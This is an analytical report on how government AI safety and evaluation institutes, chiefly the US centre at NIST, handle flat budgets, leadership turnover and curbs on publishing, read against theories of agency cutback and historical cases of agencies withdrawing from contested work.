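# How publicly funded AI safety and evaluation bodies respond to funding cuts and political challenges to their mandate

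## The bodies, their mandates and the pressure on them

An AI safety institute is a government-funded body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, during Britain's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and within a year five more jurisdictions had something similar. These bodies are small and young, and they depend on governments whose priorities change. Some have since come under pressure over their funding, their staff and leadership, the scope of their work or their freedom to publish it.

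The leaders and supporters of a public agency can respond to such pressure by giving up the contested work, bargaining with whoever controls the budget, or describing the agency's work in terms the government of the day likes. They can also recruit outside allies, or rely on expertise and neutral procedure to make the agency hard to dismiss. How much these responses can help an AI safety institute depends a good deal on what kind of body it is, who controls it and what its government has done to it so far.

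### What an institute does

The two oldest bodies have changed their names. The American one, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, began as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "The US centre" refers to it under all three names. The British one has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025, and "the UK institute" refers to it under either name.

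*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the UK and US institutes with Japan's as a "first wave". It describes all three as technical government institutions whose work is limited to the safety of advanced AI, with no general responsibility for their country's AI policy and no power to regulate.

The institutes' daily work is mainly evaluating models. A developer agrees to let an institute's staff use a model, often before its public release. The staff give the model tasks that represent a danger, such as breaking into a computer system or helping with a step towards a chemical or biological weapon, and measure how far it gets. They share what they learn with the developer and their own government. Araujo and colleagues group three other functions around evaluation: research, standards and cooperation. The research is on testing methods,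 which are still immature. The standards work turns results into guidelines. The American and Japanese bodies develop these with a light touch, while the European Union's guidelines feed into regulation. Cooperation means acting as a go-between for governments, companies and other countries' institutes.

All of this depends on developers' consent. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page that sets out the US centre's tasks, refers to voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards. Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up early to help the centre write its guidelines, while Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not. They were under no obligation to join. An Associated Press story published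 by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), contrasts this with American car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national standards.

Araujo and colleagues counted seven bodies of this general type as of October 2024. The table gives their figures for that year, with later figures for the American and British budgets.

| Body | Set up | Parent body and legal basis | Money and staff | Main work in 2024 |
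|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce; no statute of its own | $10 million (fiscal 2026); about a dozen staff in 2024 | Evaluations, standards |
| UK institute | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | About $80 million a year (2026); dozens of researchers in 2024 | Evaluations, research, international coordination |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission; regulates under the EU AI Act | €46.5 million to set up | Codes of practice, regulation, evaluations |
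| Japan's AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | | Evaluations, standards |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | Took on the role in May 2024 | | $37 million to set up (2022) | Research |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | Government announced the money in April 2024 | | C$50 million | Evaluations |
| France's AI Evaluation Centre | | | | Research and innovation, evaluations |

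The British budget is an estimate based on an Associated Press report that the US centre's $10 million was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. South Korea, India and Australia have announced institutes since 2024. The EU AI Office differs from the other bodies in the table because it regulates AI across the whole European market, and only one of its several units does the kind of testing an institute does. Araujo and colleagues exclude China's AI Safety Network from their list because they found little evidence of government involvement in it.

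They also collected complaints critics were already making in 2024. Some said the institutes were too specialised and neglected either national competitiveness and innovation or fairness and bias. Others said the institutes duplicated existing bodies, particularly those that write technical standards, or worried that closeness to industry would make them less impartial. A minister who wants to change an institute can therefore justify it with any of several credible criticisms. The complaint about specialisation is hard to answer because the critics want different things, and a body that does more for industrial competitiveness won't satisfy those who wanted more work on bias.

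### Who controls the bodies

A body's mandate, or remit, is the set of tasks it has authority to carry out and others expect of it. The US centre's closest thing to a written mandate is that NIST web page. The tasks listed there include conducting unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, assessing foreign systems, and representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". No act of Congress fixes the list, so the executive branch can rewrite it.

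The parent department is the ministry or agency that houses a body and controls its budget and appointments. The US centre has two parents, NIST and the Department of Commerce, which oversees NIST. The president nominates NIST's director and the Senate must confirm the nominee (House Science Committee, 2026), but the Commerce Department chooses the centre's head and can do so in a day.

A body has a statutory basis when an act of the legislature creates it or fixes its tasks, so ministers alone cannot abolish it or change those tasks. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has a statutory basis because Congress established it in 2021. In November 2026 the president chose a new director for the office, but a White House official told reporters that she could not serve, even as acting director, until the Senate confirmed her, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting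 National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. No such rule has slowed any leadership change at the US centre.

In the US Congress, an authorisation law permits spending on a purpose, and a separate appropriation law provides the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, in June 2026. The bill would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Even if both chambers passed it, a different set of committees would still have to provide the money. So far, the centre has had appropriations but no authorising law of its own. The institute continued to exist after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. By then Congress had already named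 it in its spending plans, which gave it some limited recognition.

A change that a superior orders is easy to mistake for a response that the body chose. In April 2026 the US centre gained a new head with a long career in government science, in place of a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, which was then at odds with the administration. In every published account, the Commerce Department or the White House made the switch, and none mentions the centre's staff taking part. From outside, however, it could look like clever adaptation by the centre. For many of the episodes that look like strategy, it is therefore important to establish who made the decision.

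### Six forms of challenge

A government can press on an institute through its money, staff, leadership, remit, publications or place in the organisation chart.

Brief examples of the last three are enough here. British ministers narrowed the UK institute's remit in February 2025, announcing that it would no longer work on bias or disinformation. The US centre stopped publishing its research in the summer of 2026, around the time that Senator Ted Budd was arguing in a letter that more of it would help American developers (Budd, 2026). In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

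These forms of pressure differ in who has to agree to them. Changing an American appropriation takes both chambers of Congress and a presidential signature. The executive branch can replace a director, rewrite a list of tasks or hold back a report without a vote, and often does so without a public explanation. This difference fits the record of the US centre, whose funding has hardly changed in three years while its name, leaders and publishing habits have all changed, some of them more than once.

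One form of pressure can also lead to another. A flat budget makes staffing difficult when private companies pay far more for the same skills. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made this point to a House hearing in July 2026, saying that the centre needed resources to recruit talented people for "tours of duty".

### Money: three years at $10 million

The centre's money comes through the yearly act that funds the Departments of Commerce and Justice and the science agencies, which the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) describes. Fiscal 2024 began in October 2023, a month before the institute was announced, and that year's bill included $10 million for it. Four senators, two from each party, had written to the appropriators to ask for the money, and they welcomed it as initial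 funding in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

The same year's legislation cut the budget of NIST, the institute's parent agency, by over 10 percent, according to a coalition letter from the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025). Congress carried the cut forward into fiscal 2025. Under those terms, according to the letter, NIST "may use up to $10 million annually" for the institute. That wording permits the spending but doesn't require it, and the money comes from NIST's own budget, so in a lean year the head of every other NIST laboratory has a reason to want it.

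The threat to NIST, the parent agency, grew much larger for fiscal 2026. The administration's June 2025 request proposed $831.9 million for the whole agency, about $628 million, or more than two-fifths, less than in fiscal 2024 (NIST, 2025). The responsible House subcommittee instead voted for an increase of nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. Appropriators went further in January 2026, agreeing to give NIST $1.85 billion, more than twice the request.

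Very little of that reached the centre. The statement accompanying the act set a minimum for NIST's AI research and measurement ("no less than" $55 million) but a maximum for the centre's share of it ("up to" $10 million), according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending. The $10 million matched the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and was roughly half of one percent of NIST's total.

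No appropriation for the centre has been smaller than the one before, but by mid-2026 members of Congress had begun to say that the funding no longer matched the job. Obernolte told Kratsios that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He had already offered an amendment to his own bill for that amount, then withdrawn it, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have voted for the amendment.

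The administration's position had also shifted by then. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee in June show a fiscal 2027 request that would raise the centre's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. (Other sources put the current level slightly below $11.0 million.) The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. In early 2025, by contrast, the centre had looked likely to be cut along with the agency. NIST tied the extra $17 million to global adoption of American AI and to dominance over foreign competitors.

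The increase remained a proposal in the autumn. According to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the House bill would provide $725 million for NIST's research, excluding community projects, which is $119 million less than the year before. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing a draft for its members to amend on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year the bill is meant to fund.

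### Staff: why a new unit was exposed

On 19 February 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. Meyer explained the next day why this threatened the institute in particular. The cuts that the administration and Musk's "efficiency" team were making across the government fell on workers still on probation, typically those in their first year of federal employment, who have much weaker protection against dismissal than established civil servants. The institute was little more than a year old and had hired most of its people recently, so most of them were still on probation. The same was true of the NIST office that ran the government's subsidies for semiconductor factories.

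A rule of this kind selects people by length of service, so it can hit an institute hardest even if nobody applying it has a view of the institute's work or knows that it exists. The episode can therefore be explained without a plan against AI safety testing, though hostility may also have played a part. Meyer discussed the reports alongside the president's dislike of his predecessor's policies, but also noted that Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, had praised NIST's scientists and their grasp of AI at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier.

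The reports described an intention to dismiss 500 people across the whole of NIST, so the figure doesn't show how many people, or what share of its staff, the institute lost. Meyer's judgement that the institute was "effectively done for" was wrong. Under its next name, the centre published an evaluation, cited in Budd's letter, of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese developer. It could hardly have done this work if it had lost most of its testers. It did lose people over the period, and the Associated Press reported departures in November 2026 but gave no number.

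The timing made the threat worse because almost nobody was in a position to argue back. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had announced her departure two weeks before the reports. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, had left at the start of the year to run the private body that coordinates American standards. Instead, the heads of three advocacy organisations defended the institute in statements to Meyer. NIST and the Commerce Department had not replied to him when his article appeared.

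### Leadership: April to November 2026

In the spring of 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the US centre. He left within days, and accounts of his departure conflict.

The department's version appeared on 23 April. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead, so by this account he never really held the job. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided on a different direction. The Washington Post's account was harsher. According to MeriTalk's later summary of it, Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The Hill's account, relayed in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*,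 was that the White House pushed him out four days after he started, also because of his ties to the company.

The two accounts have different implications for who controls the centre. If the department is right, the centre's parent department reconsidered an appointment that was barely complete, whereas if the newspapers are right, the White House bypassed both Commerce and NIST to remove a sitting director because of a former employer. The newspapers' account is better supported. Two newspapers reported it, the Associated Press later wrote that the director was "hired and then fired within days", and the department had an obvious interest in the milder account. However, none of the newspapers has produced a document, and the only evidence for the motive is what unnamed people told reporters.

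Whichever is true, the case shows a hiring problem that a small testing body cannot easily avoid. Most people who know how to evaluate the most advanced models learned to do it at the companies that make them. If a past job at a company out of favour with the president disqualifies a candidate, the pool of possible directors shrinks a great deal, and different candidates may be excluded each year as companies fall in and out of favour.

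Fall had no such liability in his background. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. In its statement, carried by The Daily Signal, the department announced him as "the next Director" of the centre and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. He resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the resignation on 20 July, and NDTV noted that the administration gave no reason.

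According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a Commerce official said everyone had understood from the outset that Fall's appointment was interim. That fits poorly with the April announcement, but it may still be true, since departments do fill posts in a hurry without saying how long they expect the person to stay. If so, the centre had been without an intended permanent director since Burns left, and its staff had spent the spring working for an interim director whom outsiders took to be permanent.

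Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting director in late July and held both jobs. A former dean of engineering at Purdue University, he had taken office at NIST on 30 June, and NIST (2026) announced his confirmation a week later. He was the agency's first confirmed director since Locascio left about eighteen months earlier. He was now responsible for a unit with $10 million as well as an agency with $1.85 billion.

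Commerce officials told Axios in July that they expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks, and Raman had reportedly begun looking at candidates. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the post was still empty and Raman was still filling in.

Meanwhile, other parts of the government were taking up work close to the centre's own. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses, it did not name the centre among the agencies involved, according to the report that PYMNTS relayed. In late November, a White House official listed the bodies that work closely with the chair of the president's new Super Intelligence Force. The list included the National Security Agency and the Treasury but not the centre. One official's list is weak evidence, and the centre may well contribute without publicity. Still, its acting head also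 has a whole agency to run, which leaves the centre poorly placed to ask to be included.

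## General theories of how agencies respond to cuts and hostility

Several theories describe how public agencies respond to losing money and political support. Charles Levine, a scholar of public administration, studied managers who have to shrink an agency. The economist Albert Hirschman asked when people leave a failing organisation and when they stay and complain. Christine Oliver, a management scholar, classified the ways organisations give in to outside pressure or resist it. None of them was writing about a small technical unit inside a ministry, and some of their ideas fit such a unit better than others.

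### Levine on why agencies shrink

*Literature Review on Cutback Management* (Raudla, Savi and Randma-Liiv, 2013) dates the field to Levine's 1978 article *Organizational Decline and Cutback Management*. Levine used "cutback management" to mean leading an organisation towards using fewer resources and doing less. He classified the causes of decline as internal or external to the agency, and as either political or economic/technical.

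That gave him four causes. "Problem depletion" is external and political, and happens when the problem an agency was set up to address eases or the public stops caring about it. "Environmental entropy" is external and economic, as when a city's tax base shrinks. "Organisational atrophy" is internal decay caused by muddled responsibilities, weak oversight or bad incentives. "Political vulnerability" is an internal fragility that leaves an agency unable to resist cuts.

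Of the causes of organizational decline that Levine identified, political vulnerability best fits the AI safety institutes. He associated it with small size, changes of leadership, weak expertise and no record of excellence. He suspected that an agency's age might predict it better than any of these, because old agencies rarely die, a claim that later statistical studies of agency termination take up. By November 2026 the US centre was three years old, had $10 million a year and had no permanent head, with the director of NIST filling in. Of the factors Levine listed, it looks strong only in expertise.

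Levine distinguished tactics that resist decline from tactics that smooth it. Managers can resist decline by finding new clients, cultivating legislators, mobilising the people who depend on the agency, or trimming a popular service just enough for the public to notice. They can smooth it by cutting programmes with little prestige or weak clients, or by lending experts or handing over work to other agencies.

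### The paradoxes of cutting

In a second article, *More on Cutback Management* (1979), Levine explained why shrinking an agency is harder than reversing the steps by which it grew. An agency's parts come to depend on one another, so removing the newest can disable an older one. Managers also tend to start late because people refuse to believe the cuts are real or expect the money to come back, which Levine called the "Tooth Fairy Syndrome."

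Managers are advised to consult staff about cuts, but people who help to plan cuts tend to protect their own units, a problem he called the participation paradox. Equal percentage cuts also penalise efficient units, which have already removed their waste and must cut useful work, while wasteful units can absorb the same cut with little harm.

The "free exiter" problem is the paradox that matters most for an AI safety institute. Free exiters are employees who leave before they have to share the pain of cuts. The people with the best outside offers can leave first, and they are often the ones the agency most needs. According to Raudla and colleagues, Levine added in 1984 that they are also often the people best qualified to carry out the changes a crisis demands. AI companies pay far more than governments for people who can test advanced models, so an institute has many potential free exiters.

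### A worked example

A hypothetical testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year. Its 40 staff cost $187,500 each, or $7.5 million in total, and the other $2.5 million pays for computing, contracts and travel. Fourteen staff test cyber capabilities, eleven test chemical and biological ones, nine write standards, and six engineers maintain the software that every test runs on.

The centre then loses $2 million. If its other costs are fixed, it has $5.5 million left for salaries, which pays for 29 of its 40 posts. A 20 percent budget cut therefore removes 11 posts, or 27.5 percent. The table compares three ways to make the cut, excluding severance pay.

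| Option | Posts lost | Full-year saving | Skills lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 11: four cyber testers, three chemical and biological testers, two standards writers, two engineers | $2.06 million | Some of every skill, including rare ones |
| Dropping one programme | 11: the whole chemical and biological team | $2.06 million | One field completely |
| Hiring freeze, with 15% leaving each year | 6, decided by who resigns | $1.125 million | Probably those that companies pay most for |

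Equal cuts look fair and spare the director from choosing which team should lose the most. But Levine warned that a cut that barely affects a large, unspecialised unit can stop a small, specialised one from functioning. If the three departing biologists include the only virologist, the remaining eight may be unable to run some of their tests at all. With four engineers instead of six, every team waits longer for working software. Levine's 1984 rule of thumb was that equal cuts suit reductions of up to about 7 percent in one year or 15 percent over three, and this cut is far larger.

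Dropping the chemical and biological programme leaves the other teams intact, but it ends work that the centre might need years to rebuild. It also makes the choice of what to cut political. Managers sometimes cut the unit with the least power to resist, which may not be the one doing the least valuable work.

Even a full year's savings from the six departures would leave the centre $875,000 short, and if the six people leave at even intervals, the freeze would save only about $560,000 in the first year. A second year of the freeze would bring the centre down to 29 posts, but by then it would have overspent its reduced budget by about $1.8 million in total. The director would have to find that money elsewhere, probably by dismissing people after all.

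The director also doesn't choose who leaves under a hiring freeze. Cyber testers and engineers are likely to have the best offers, so the centre could keep all nine of its standards writers but lose the people whose results the standards depend on, and the freeze would stop it from replacing them. Raudla and colleagues found that scholars of cutbacks still tend to prefer freezes to layoffs because freezes cause less fear. Layoffs can prompt further resignations. If 15 percent of the remaining 29 staff left in the following year, the centre would lose about four more people it had meant to keep.

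### What later studies found

Levine expected governments to begin with equal cuts, because spreading the losses causes less conflict, and to turn to targeted cuts as the shortfall lasted longer and deepened. Researchers have tested this mostly on American cities, by comparing what departments lost as revenue fell. The studies reviewed by Raudla and colleagues reached conflicting results.

Levine, Irene Rubin and George Wolohojian found the expected shift in Cincinnati and Oakland in the 1970s, and Levine found it again in police departments in 92 cities between 1976 and 1981. However, Bartle found no systematic link between the severity of the shortage and the type of cut in 61 cities in New York State between 1990 and 1992. Downs and Rocke found no such link either in Pittsburgh and San Diego, each of which they followed for roughly three decades. Their evidence supported a simpler explanation,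 that officials cut whatever spending they are free to cut.

National governments have received less attention. Dunsire and Hood examined British departments between 1975 and 1985 and found little sign of equal cuts at the start. More departments lost staff than lost spending. They found part of the sequence Levine predicted, but the stages came so close together that Dunsire and Hood doubted whether a deepening crisis had caused it.

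The idea that officials cut what they can control is probably the most useful of these findings for AI safety institutes. For example, an official short of funds could easily take the US centre's money, because Congress permits but doesn't require NIST to spend it on the centre. This applies a finding about cities to a federal laboratory, though, and none of these studies examined a small testing body whose government disliked its work.

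The evidence that cuts shift decisions to higher levels of government is more consistent. Heads of units rarely volunteer their own programmes for cuts, so finance ministries and political leaders set the totals and often exclude career officials from the important choices. One exception is when a finance ministry sets a ceiling and lets agencies decide how to stay within it.

How managers carry out cuts may also matter. Chadwick and colleagues studied 114 American hospitals in 1996 and 1997 and found that those which showed more concern for employees' morale during layoffs did better financially afterwards. The study relied on reports from executives and personnel managers, and better-run hospitals may also have treated their staff better, so it doesn't establish that concern for morale improved financial performance.

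Other scholars question the whole approach. Rubin, in *Downsizing*, disputes that cutbacks will improve management and that what is good for business is good for government. Bozeman, in *Hard lessons from hard times*, criticizes public administration scholars for often treating decline as a self-contained set of problems to be fixed. His criticism also applies to the worked example, which starts with a $2 million cut and doesn't explain why the government made it.

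### Hirschman on leaving and complaining

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about how people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit), as customers do when they change brands, or they can complain or organise to change things from within (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and so gives them more time to change it through voice.

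Exit and voice can undermine each other. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people who would have complained most effectively. Their departure did little to alarm its managers because the railway, as a public body, could survive the lost revenue.

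This extends Levine's free exiter problem. When an institute's best testers leave, it loses their skills and the people whose objections its superiors would have found hardest to dismiss. Voice is also weakened because the person who complains bears the burden while everyone benefits from any improvement, so some staff will keep quiet and hope that a colleague speaks up.

The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because a superior may listen to someone who could credibly resign. But officials often don't threaten to resign. Hirschman discussed members of Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts, and whose colleagues came to expect and discount their dissent. *Listen Closely*, Adelman's essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book, begins with James Mattis, who resigned as defence secretary after two years of profound disagreements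 with Donald Trump. Marissa Golden applied Hirschman's categories to civil servants under Ronald Reagan.

Some evidence suggests that public employees leave when their conditions worsen. *Do Benefit Cuts Encourage Public Employees to Leave?*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, examined a 2005 Rhode Island reform that reduced pension benefits for some current workers. In the four years after the reform, workers whose benefits it reduced left their government jobs at a significantly higher rate than workers it spared. This supports the idea of exit, but the finding is about how many employees left, while the free exiter problem depends on which employees left.

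The evidence that the ablest people leave a declining organisation first is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Bedeian and Armenakis (1998), in *The cesspool syndrome*, argue that this happens and that the weaker managers who remain then drive away or turn down good recruits. They think public agencies are especially prone to this, but their main figure comes from a Louis Harris and Associates survey of companies, not agencies. A fifth of the 406 restructured companies surveyed said they had lost the wrong people. Bedeian and Armenakis also say that they have no tested model.

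### Oliver on giving in and resisting

Hirschman's categories suit individuals better than agencies, because an employee can leave a government and a government unit usually can't. Oliver's article *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) deals with the organisation as a whole. She objected to theories in which organisations simply conform to the expectations of governments, professions and the public, and she set out five possible responses, from the most passive to the most active:

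- **Acquiescence** means conforming, whether from habit, by imitating others or by deliberately complying.
- **Compromise** means balancing conflicting demands, meeting some of them, or bargaining.
- **Avoidance** means hiding a failure to conform, shielding the organisation's work from inspection, or moving out of the area where the demands apply.
- **Defiance** means ignoring the demands, contesting them or attacking those who make them.
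- **Manipulation** means co-opting the source of the pressure, influencing its standards or trying to control it.

Oliver also predicted that organisations would conform more readily if they expected conformity to bring legitimacy or efficiency, if they depended heavily on whoever was making the demand, or if the law compelled them. They would resist more when the demand took away their discretion, or when the people they answered to wanted incompatible things.

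### Fitting the five strategies to the theories

The table matches five strategies (withdrawal, negotiation, reframing, coalition-building and professionalisation) with the closest ideas in Levine, Hirschman and Oliver. The matches are interpretations, since none of the three used this set of strategies.

| Strategy | Levine | Hirschman | Oliver | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Cutting programmes with weak support; free exiters | Exit, if staff leave | Acquiescence or avoidance | Hirschman has no term for a body that drops work while its staff stay |
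| Negotiation | Seeking exemptions from budget and staffing rules | Voice | Compromise | A parent department may do the bargaining |
| Reframing | Finding new clients and purposes | No close match | Avoidance if the work stays the same; acquiescence if it changes | Ministers may have ordered the new description |
| Coalition-building | Mobilising clients; cultivating legislators | Voice, through outsiders | Manipulation | Supporters may act without being asked |
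| Professionalisation | Strengthening expertise | No close match | Manipulation, by influencing the standards others apply | Experts may follow good procedure for its own sake |

Professionalisation is the strategy that fits Oliver's categories worst. Publishing methods opens an agency's work to inspection, whereas Oliver's "avoidance" includes shielding work from inspection. "Manipulation" is also a poor description of testers who follow sound procedure because they believe in it. Daniel Carpenter's theory of bureaucratic reputation, which concerns what an agency's various audiences believe about its abilities, is a better guide to this strategy.

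None of the five strategies corresponds to what Oliver calls defiance. The head of a unit that openly refused its minister's instructions would probably soon be replaced. Individuals can still defy their superiors, for example by resigning in public, but the unit may go on complying.

The larger difficulty is that Oliver assumed an organisation has some freedom to choose. British ministers removed bias from the UK institute's remit in February 2025, and her scheme would class the institute's response as acquiescence. But an institute inside a ministry has no practical way to refuse such a decision. It would be expected to comply whether its leaders welcomed the change, regretted it or had suggested it themselves, so the label does not show what their strategy was. Oliver's own theory also predicts that a unit whose only funder is its legal superior will nearly always conform.

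Her prediction about incompatible demands is more useful in the American case, where Congress and the administration disagreed sharply over NIST's budget for fiscal 2026. Such disagreement creates room for compromise, but members of Congress and department heads are best placed to use it because they control votes, budgets and appointments. The centre's staff have little to bargain with beyond their expertise and the possibility that they will leave.

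## Withdrawal from contested work

"Withdrawal" can mean three things. An agency can stop doing a type of work, it can continue the work but stop publishing it, or individuals can leave while the agency's tasks stay the same. Different people make these decisions, and some are easier to undo than others. A director who has stopped publishing can start again within weeks if the testing has continued, but rebuilding a dissolved team can take years, and nobody can order people who have resigned to come back.

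### The case for giving something up

The argument for strategic withdrawal is that an agency can protect most of its work by sacrificing the part that draws the attacks. It has three premises:

1. The attackers object to one function and not to the agency as a whole.
2. The agency can detach that function without ruining the rest of its work.
3. The attackers will stop once the function has gone.

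Even then, dropping the contested function makes sense only if the reduced risk of abolition outweighs the loss of that work. Suppose a director values the function at 10 and everything else the agency does at 90, and sees a 30 percent chance that politicians will abolish the agency if it keeps the function. Keeping it then has an expected value of 70 percent of 100, or 70. Dropping it leaves work worth 90, so dropping it is better only if that lowers the chance of abolition below about 22 percent. If the function and the rest of the work are each worth 50, keeping the function still has an expected value of 70, while dropping it yields only 50 even if that removes the risk of abolition completely.

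A large department with dozens of programmes can often lose one without much harm. An AI safety institute does a few closely connected things, so the contested work may be a large part of its value. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that withdrawal will teach the institute's opponents that pressure works.

### Back surgeons and the health-research agency

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research in 1989, with support from both parties, to find out which medical treatments work. The law also made it responsible for clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on treatment. In December 1994 the agency published a guideline on acute low back pain. Its expert panel favoured simple painkillers and staying active over long bed rest, and recommended surgery for only a small minority of patients.

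Some spine surgeons were already angry with the agency. It had funded a research team, led by the physician Richard Deyo, that reviewed the published studies of spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae. The team found no randomised trials supporting the operation. Deyo and colleagues described the reaction in *The Messenger under Attack* (1997). The North American Spine Society attacked the team's work, and a back surgeon founded a lobby group that urged Congress to stop funding the agency. A manufacturer of screws used in fusion operations sued to block the guideline.

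The timing helped the surgeons, because Republicans had just won both chambers of Congress and wanted programmes to cut. In 1995 the House backed a budget with no money for the agency, which survived because the Senate rejected the plan. Its budget still fell by about a fifth, from roughly $159 million to $125 million.

The agency's leaders stopped producing guidelines in 1996, after issuing 19. Instead, they paid universities and research organisations to review the evidence, and left it to medical societies and insurers to turn the reviews into advice. In December 1999 Congress reauthorised the agency as the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, removing "policy" from its name and ending the requirement that it support guidelines. By fiscal 2001 its budget had reached about $270 million, more than twice the 1996 figure.

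The case most strongly supports the premise about detachment. Much of the work of producing a guideline is reviewing the evidence, and the agency kept doing that while others took on the job of telling surgeons what to do.

The surgeons objected to one function of the agency, but *AHCPR and the Changing Politics of Health Services Research* (Gray, Gusmano and Collins, 2003) also traces the hostility to the agency's association with Bill Clinton's failed health reform. Republicans who disliked the agency for that reason, or who simply wanted to save money, were not particularly interested in its work on back pain.

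It is also hard to show that ending the guidelines satisfied anyone. The agency was in the most danger of abolition in 1995, before it gave up the guidelines, so giving them up can't explain why it survived that year. Giving them up may well have made the 1999 law easier to pass, but by then the agency also had a new director, John Eisenberg, who worked hard to win over doctors and legislators. In late 1999 the Institute of Medicine also published a report on deaths from medical errors, which gave Congress a new reason to fund research on patient safety.

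Any peace the agency gained was temporary, because conceding to one set of opponents does not protect an agency from later ones with different reasons. House appropriators proposed abolishing it in 2012 and again in 2015. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would merge the agency with a policy office into a new Office of Strategy, and large layoffs followed within days. The department could dismiss the people who carried out the 1999 law even though it could not repeal the law itself. By then the dispute over back surgery was thirty years old and had no visible part in the decision.

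### Gun research after 1996

The second case began in the early 1990s, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, funded research on gun injuries through its injury centre. One of these studies, published by Arthur Kellermann and colleagues in 1993, found that keeping a gun at home was associated with a higher risk of homicide there. The National Rifle Association and its allies in Congress tried to close the whole injury centre.

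They failed, but in 1996 Congress passed an amendment by Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican, that barred the injury centre from using its money to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress also redirected $2.6 million of the centre's budget, the amount the centre had spent on gun research the year before, to research on brain injury.

Although the amendment did not forbid research, the CDC's leaders stopped nearly all of the agency's funding for gun research and kept it very low for more than two decades. The advocacy group Mayors Against Illegal Guns calculated in *Access Denied* (2013) that the funding had fallen by 96 percent.

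The CDC withdrew further than the law required, but its leaders had reasons. The line between research and promotion was unclear, because a finding that guns in the home are dangerous helps the case for gun control whether or not the researcher intends it. Funding a gun study could also endanger the whole injury centre, whereas funding none risked only complaints from researchers. The $2.6 million transfer had shown that Congress was serious about the warning.

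The injury centre survived by withdrawing from gun research. The gun lobby objected mainly to that one line of research, and the centre could drop it without damaging its work on falls or car crashes. But the research was lost, which Dickey himself came to regret. In 2012 he and Mark Rosenberg, who had run the centre during the dispute, jointly called for the research to resume. In 2018 Congress stated that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, and for fiscal 2020 it provided $25 million, split between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health. The withdrawal had lasted far longer than the political conditions that led to it, partly because no official had an incentive to be the first to test what Congress would allow.

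### The order to stop publishing

Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carried a Wall Street Journal story from 9 June 2026, reports that administration officials told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The officials included Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. The halt was to last while the administration carried out an executive order from the previous week that gave security agencies a larger role in testing. The centre went on evaluating models for the government's own use. All of this came from unnamed people. In the remarks the paper printed, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

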